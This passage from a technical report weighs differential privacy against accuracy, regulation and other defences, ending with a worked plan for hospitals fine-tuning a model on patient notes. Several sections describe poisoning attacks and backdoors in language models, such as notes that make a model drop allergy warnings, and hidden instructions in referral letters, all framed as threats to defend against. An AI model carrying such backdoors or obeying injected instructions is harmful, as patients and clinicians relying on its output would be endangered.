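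Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to noise spreading the model's probability over more possible next words. An ordinary model may assign nearly all the probability to a name it has seen several times. If noise has weakened the association between that name and its context, the private model still writes a fluent sentence but uses a plausible wrong name.

Researchers tested how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it. They invented 30 facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at the stronger privacy setting of ε = 13, 60 times was not enough. A model trained from random weights did worse.

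The failure was this complete because the noise was large relative to the batches. The privacy guarantee did not require it, since group privacy allows almost any amount of learning for a fact with 60 copies. These thresholds would not carry over to a much larger run. VaultGemma has a stricter ε than any model in this experiment and still beats the non-private GPT-2 at trivia, because its batches of half a million sequences dilute the noise.

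### Larger losses for rare groups

Noise also does more harm where there are fewer examples to outweigh it. If ten images in a batch of 1,000 medical images show a rare condition, their gradients can add up to at most 10 clipping lengths, while those of the other 990 can add up to as much as 990. The same noise obscures both. Clipping adds to the problem if the rare images have unusually long gradients, because it shortens those the most.

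Xu and Chen give a theory of this for the small image network described earlier. They define a feature-to-noise ratio F, the strength of a group's distinguishing pattern divided by the noise on the average gradient. In their upper limit on a group's loss, the part due to privacy noise is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\Lambda\,\gamma\,F},$$

where γ is the group's share of the training data, m is the number of neurons per class, and Λ gets smaller the more clipping shrinks that group's gradients. If two groups have equally strong patterns but one is a tenth the size, this part is ten times larger for the smaller group. Members of the same class can also fare differently, because an unusual-looking example has both a smaller γ and, often, a weaker pattern.

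Models trained without DP are also less accurate on rare groups, but a larger dataset steadily reduces the problem. With DP, the noise adds an error that remains after long training and, for a fixed privacy budget, grows with the number of steps. Xu and Chen also show that a gradual increase in noise can cause a sudden drop in accuracy when the noise becomes strong enough to change many borderline predictions at once. Their proofs assume two classes and artificial data with cleanly separated patterns, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real hospital.

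Limited evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. Private models often kept their accuracy on well-structured imaging tasks, even with strong privacy, but strict privacy often caused severe losses on more complex or less common kinds of data. The losses differed between demographic groups in ways that varied with the data and the task, though most of the studies did not report results by group.

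Without those results, a small average drop in accuracy is weakly reassuring. If 2% of patients have a rare condition and the model's accuracy for them falls from 80% to 40%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points.

Private training's loss of accuracy on rare cases is hard to separate from its protection against poisoning. The same limit applies to how much the model can learn from a few dozen malicious records and from the records of a few dozen patients with a rare disease. Larger batches dilute the noise, which helps the model learn from both.

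### Why fine-tuning costs less

Most of the severe losses above come from models that learned everything through noisy gradients. A fine-tuned model has less to learn from them, and developers can also train fewer weights. If they add 10 million trainable weights to a six-billion-weight model and freeze the rest, the noise vector is about 24 times shorter than if they trained all six billion.

The measured losses in accuracy are correspondingly smaller. In the AMULET tests, fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter model at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points. In the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.6 points on science and 6.1 points on AI, while VaultGemma trailed Gemma 3 by 10.9 and 8.7 points respectively. The comparison is rough because the models differ and VaultGemma's ε of 2 is much stricter.

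Pretraining helps less when the public data differs more from the private data. Xu and Chen prove this for their small network, where the benefit shrinks as the patterns in the two datasets diverge. A model pretrained on holiday photographs may therefore be a poor starting point for an unusual kind of scan. Xu and Chen suggest freezing parts of the network in stages during private training to strengthen the useful patterns relative to the noise.

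Choosing the public data more carefully can recover some of the loss. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses part of the privacy budget to find the best mixture of public sources for a given private dataset. The researchers trained a small model on each of 16 kinds of public text and used these models to choose the mixture for pretraining a larger one. They then fine-tuned the larger model on Enron emails, with a privacy guarantee that covered all of a user's data together. At ε = 1, its perplexity was about 13% lower than with an equal mixture of the 16 sources.

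None of this resolves the earlier objection that the public data stays unprotected. Private fine-tuning suits a company that needs to protect only its own records, the case Sinha discussed in the June 2026 talk.

Private training has the smallest drawbacks when the model is small and the data comes from a great many people, as with Google's Gboard keyboard. Daly and colleagues compared two private models in a live test and found that the more private one caused no meaningful change in typing. The test didn't include a model trained without differential privacy, so it doesn't show how either would compare with one.

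## How security and privacy frameworks weigh the trade-offs

A developer who accepts the drawbacks of private training still has to decide how strong the privacy guarantee should be and which other defences to add. Four official texts are relevant to these decisions, two from NIST and two from the European Union. None of them requires a particular value of ε or treats privacy and robustness as goals that can conflict.

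| Text | Names DP? | Value of ε | Privacy against robustness | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines on DP (SP 800-226) | Yes, as its subject | None required; the draft called 1 or less conservative | The draft covers accuracy and bias instead | Voluntary |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2) | Yes, against privacy attacks and poisoning | None | Missing from its list of trade-offs | Voluntary |
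| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | None | Not addressed | Binding on high-risk systems once it applies |
| EU data protection board, Opinion 28/2024 | Yes, as an example | None | Not addressed | Guides the regulators who enforce the GDPR |

### NIST's guidance

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of SP 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims. It gave the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the data. Without standards, a buyer has little basis for judging that promise.

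In the December 2023 draft, Near and Darais arranged what a buyer should check as a pyramid. The values of ε and the unit of privacy are at the top, the algorithm and its implementation are in the middle, and access control, trust assumptions and data collection are at the bottom. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so a small ε gives little protection if the raw data is badly guarded. Near and Darais described ε ≤ 1 as a conservative choice that gives strong privacy in most cases. They noted that many deployments use values up to 20, where the protection depends heavily on the situation, and they listed how to set ε as an open question. They hoped a later standard would prescribe settings, so that experts could certify products for buyers who cannot check the mathematics.

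In NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list DP as a defence against targeted poisoning, but warn that it may lower accuracy and that developers have to weigh this for each application. They expect clipping and DP to help only partly against malicious updates in federated learning. They also recommend privacy audits alongside privacy proofs, because developers often choose a large ε to keep their results useful, as in the 2020 US census (ε = 19.61).

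A US Commerce Department directive of June 4, 2026 forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to add noise to their publications, which rules out differential privacy for those statistics. Dwork (2026) criticises the directive in *An American privacy emergency*. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, by Desfontaines, quotes the directive as covering "any statistical product", which means published statistics and not model training.

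Vassilev and colleagues describe trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, explainability and robustness, and privacy and fairness. They advise developers to measure together all the properties they care about, and to reject a design if another does better on one property and no worse on the rest. This is sound advice for combining DP with a poisoning defence, though they do not discuss that pair. They leave each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

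### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers have to state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This single duty covers most of the threats in this report, but the article has no rule for cases where a measure against one threat weakens protection against another. Providers have to decide what balance is "appropriate" and be able to defend their decision.

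Much of the Act already applies. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and summarise their training data. Developers whose models pose systemic risks have also had to run adversarial tests and protect the models against theft and tampering.

Article 15 was originally due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind makers of medical devices. Providers of stand-alone systems can find their current date in the consolidated text.

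The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers any model that contains personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on when a model counts as anonymous and so falls outside the regulation. The board said that a model isn't anonymous simply because it consists of numbers, and that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting a person's data from it and the chance of obtaining that data through ordinary queries must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

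The European Data Protection Board lists differential privacy among the measures that count in a developer's favour. It also expects developers to document what they did and provide evidence from tests, including membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks.

A small ε is good evidence that a model is anonymous under the EDPB's test, but it is not enough to establish this. At ε = 2, the extraction limit given earlier is tiny for a random nine-digit number but 74% for a diagnosis that an attacker could already guess 10% of the time. The DP guarantee also limits only the influence of one unit of data, whereas the EDPB's test covers any personal data in the model, including facts that many records share.

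### When one defence undermines another

Developers often want to be able to prove that a stolen model is theirs. One way is to watermark the model by adding certain records to its training data, such as pictures with absurd labels. If a suspect model reproduces those labels, it is probably a copy. Waheed and colleagues point out that these records are usually unlike the rest of the data, and that the check works because the model has memorised them. DP-SGD limits this kind of memorisation.

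Suppose the owner watermarks a model by adding 100 unrelated pictures to its training data, each with a random label out of ten. A model that never saw them would match about 10 labels by luck. If we ignore δ, a model trained at ε = 1 can match at most about 27 on average, and one trained at ε = 0.1 at most about 11. In principle, 27 matches would still be convincing evidence that the model was trained on the pictures, because the chance of getting more than 20 by luck is less than 1 in 1,000. But 27 is the worst case for privacy, and a typical private model memorises much less. At ε = 8 there is no useful limit, so the watermark may survive. Watermark records are in effect the canaries used in a privacy audit, so a watermark that is easy to read shows that the true ε is large.

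Sebastian Szyller, one of AMULET's developers, and N. Asokan studied such conflicts in 2022. They found no settings that kept both the ownership check and private training working well. They could avoid the conflict by redesigning the check so that it did not depend on what DP suppresses, but this did not resolve the conflict with defences against adversarial examples.

The owner could also mark thousands of records with the same trigger, since a backdoor with 3,367 poisoned records survived DP-SGD in the AMULET tests. But the owner would then be shipping a model with a deliberate backdoor, and any good filter for poisoned data would delete the marked records before training. Fingerprinting avoids both problems because it adds nothing to the training data. It compares how the two finished models behave, for example on adversarial examples.

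A survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan traces many side effects of this kind to overfitting and memorisation. This helps predict how DP will combine with other methods. DP weakens both attacks and defences that need a memorised record.

Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to steal a model by training a copy on its answers. On a set of face photographs, the copy's agreement with the original rose from 88% to nearly 100% as they strengthened the adversarial training. The original also became less accurate, so the share of matching answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%. Waheed and colleagues caution that their adversarial training was weak on the harder datasets, so the effect may not hold for better defences.

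Keeping records for investigations creates a different conflict between security and privacy. Vassilev and colleagues recommend "poison forensics", which traces a backdoor discovered after release to the training records that caused it. This requires the developer to keep the training data, details of where each record came from, and perhaps how it affected training. DP doesn't protect this archive, so anyone who steals it gets the records themselves, however small ε was.

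Deleting the archive would protect privacy but leave the developer unable to find the attacker. As a compromise, each contributor could keep its own records, while the developer keeps only a coded identifier, the source and the date for each record. The identifiers should depend on a secret key, because anyone can compute an ordinary hash of a guessed record and look for a match. Investigators can then ask one contributor for a few records instead of holding everyone's. DP probably also makes tracing harder, because investigators look for the effect of individual records, which DP reduces.

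### How filtering changes the guarantee

A developer who removes suspicious records and then runs DP-SGD on the rest gets a privacy guarantee for the filtered dataset. But people want to know what would change if nobody had collected their data, which requires a guarantee for the original dataset. That guarantee depends on how much one record can alter what the filter keeps. If adding or removing a record changes the filtered dataset by at most c records, group privacy turns a training guarantee of ε into cε for the whole process, and δ grows even faster.

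A filter that judges each record separately by a fixed rule has c = 1, so it leaves the guarantee intact. For example, the filter might drop every note that a classifier trained on public text gives a suspicion score above 0.9. Each record passes or fails without affecting the decision about any other record.

The privacy guarantee weakens when the filter's cutoff depends on the data. Suppose 10,000 notes have anomaly scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the filter drops everything more than three standard deviations above the mean. It removes about 13 notes. Now add one note with a score of 100. The standard deviation rises to about 1.4 and the cutoff to about 4.2, so nearly all of the 13 notes return to the training set. Because one record has changed the status of about 13 others, a stated ε of 2 becomes about 26.

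Deduplication, which otherwise complements DP, has the same flaw. If the filter deletes every text that closely resembles another, adding one record can cause it to delete several others. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that deduplicating data before private training can completely invalidate the privacy guarantee.

The simplest remedy is to choose the cutoff in advance, using public or invented records. A developer who needs the real data to set the cutoff can calculate it with DP. If the cutoff uses a privacy budget of ε₁ and training uses ε₂, the total is at most ε₁ + ε₂. The filter must then apply the noisy cutoff to each record separately.

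### A hospital group's decision

Suppose five hospitals want to fine-tune a language model on the notes of 200,000 patients so it can draft discharge letters. They plan to share the model with other clinics, so they have to assume an attacker will get its weights.

An attacker might try to extract a patient's details, or find out whether someone was treated at the group's psychiatric unit. Someone with a stolen staff account might insert notes that teach the model to omit an allergy warning whenever a certain phrase appears. The pretrained model could contain a backdoor before the hospitals download it. After the model is released, a referral letter could contain hidden instructions to it. A thief might also steal the notes directly from the training server.

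DP addresses extraction and membership inference, and it helps against a few poisoned records. The other threats require ordinary security measures, such as a trusted source for the pretrained model, strict control of access to the notes, and limits on what the finished system can do. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that attacks using hidden instructions will sometimes succeed. The drafting tool should therefore not be able to send a letter or open another patient's file.

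The unit of privacy should be a patient, including all of that person's notes at all five sites. If the unit were a single note, a patient with 30 notes and ε = 1 per note would have a total ε of 30, which guarantees almost nothing. Before training, the hospitals have to match patients across sites, because someone registered under two numbers would count as two people and have twice the stated ε.

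This unit still leaves gaps. A daughter's notes may describe her mother's cancer, but the mother's privacy guarantee does not cover those notes. Doctors' names and phone numbers appear in the notes of thousands of patients, so the model could learn them at any reasonable ε. The hospitals should redact these details before training.

**The privacy budget.** The table gives rough figures from the bell-curve approximation for batches of about 10,000 patients, 500 training steps and δ = 10⁻⁷. The last column assumes a backdoor with a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing by accident, and an attacker who controls all the notes of five invented patients.

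| ε | Noise multiplier | Most members an attack can catch at 1% false positives | Highest chance of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.8% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6% | about 60% |

Raising ε from 2 to 4 roughly doubles the limit on membership inference, which is still low, but it nearly removes the guarantee against poisoned data from five patients. The influence of the five adds up, so the poisoning guarantee becomes too weak to be useful at a lower ε than the privacy guarantee does. Real attacks usually need many more records than the worst case, so ε = 4 would not make the model easy to poison, but protection would depend on filters and experiments instead of a proof.

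A reasonable starting point is ε = 2, provided the model is still useful. The hospitals can reduce the noise by training fewer weights. At ε = 2, the length of the noise vector is about 0.9 times the clipping length with 10 million trainable weights and 0.3 times with one million. If the hospitals kept the model on their own servers, access controls would provide part of the protection, and a somewhat larger ε would be easier to justify.

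**Defences against poisoning.** DP does not usefully limit poisoning if an attacker controls the records system at one hospital, which holds perhaps 40,000 patients' notes. The hospitals need to log who wrote each note, check that nobody has altered it since, and exclude accounts with suspicious activity. They can also filter the text for odd character strings or repeated phrases, as long as the filter follows fixed rules.

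No filter will catch every poisoned record. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural pattern in the data without further assumptions about the attack. Twenty notes that link an unusual drug to unusual advice could be poison, or they could describe the correct treatment for a rare disease. Clinicians should review such notes before they are deleted, judging each one separately so that the privacy proof still holds.

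A security safeguard can weaken the privacy guarantee. Suppose the hospitals limit each staff account to 1,000 training notes, so that one stolen account cannot dominate the training set. A patient has 20 notes by a doctor who has reached the limit. Removing this patient frees 20 places, which notes from 20 other patients may fill. The training set then changes for 21 patients, and the guarantee weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 42. A safer rule keeps each note with a fixed probability, based on staffing records rather than the notes, so that the decision about one patient's notes doesn't affect anyone else's.

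**The order of work.** Filtering has to come before private training, because DP-SGD produces a model and not a cleaned dataset, and a later filter would not remove what the model had already learned. The steps are:

1. Match patients across the five sites and set aside a separate group of patients for testing.
2. Redact names, numbers and addresses.
3. Filter each note by rules fixed in advance on public or invented notes.
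4. Limit the number of notes per patient, choosing at random among that patient's own notes.
5. Fine-tune with DP-SGD, drawing random batches of patients and accounting for every run that uses their notes.
6. Test the finished model.

If the hospitals are not allowed to pool their notes, each site can run the first four steps itself, except the matching, which needs a shared coded identifier. The hospitals should test learning rates and batch sizes on public notes, because every trial on their own notes adds to the privacy loss if its results influence the released model.

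Before releasing the model, the hospitals can plant invented patients with random identity numbers in the training data and then try to extract the numbers. They should run the same attack on a model trained without DP and kept on the secure server. If the attack fails on that model too, it is too weak to test the private model. An audit can also show whether the software leaks more than the stated ε allows.

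To test their defences against poisoning, the hospitals can plant a harmless backdoor in a trial run on public notes. They should vary the number of poisoned patients and test the filter and DP-SGD together, since each may change how well the other works. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that whoever proposes a defence also try to break it, so the testers should know the filter's rules and design poisoned notes to get past it.

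Clinicians should check drafted letters for false statements and missed warnings, with separate results for each hospital, age group and rare condition. The privacy guarantee does not cover the test patients, because they were not in the training set. Publishing an exact score for a group of six people could reveal something about one of them, so detailed results for small groups should stay inside the hospitals.

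The hospitals should write down the pass marks before they see any results. If the model fails on rare conditions, they can recruit more sites, restrict the model to common cases, or raise ε and accept weaker guarantees against both privacy leaks and poisoning. They can also decide not to share the model. The GDPR can still allow them to use a model that does not count as anonymous, but they would need a legal basis and would have to protect the model as they protect the notes.
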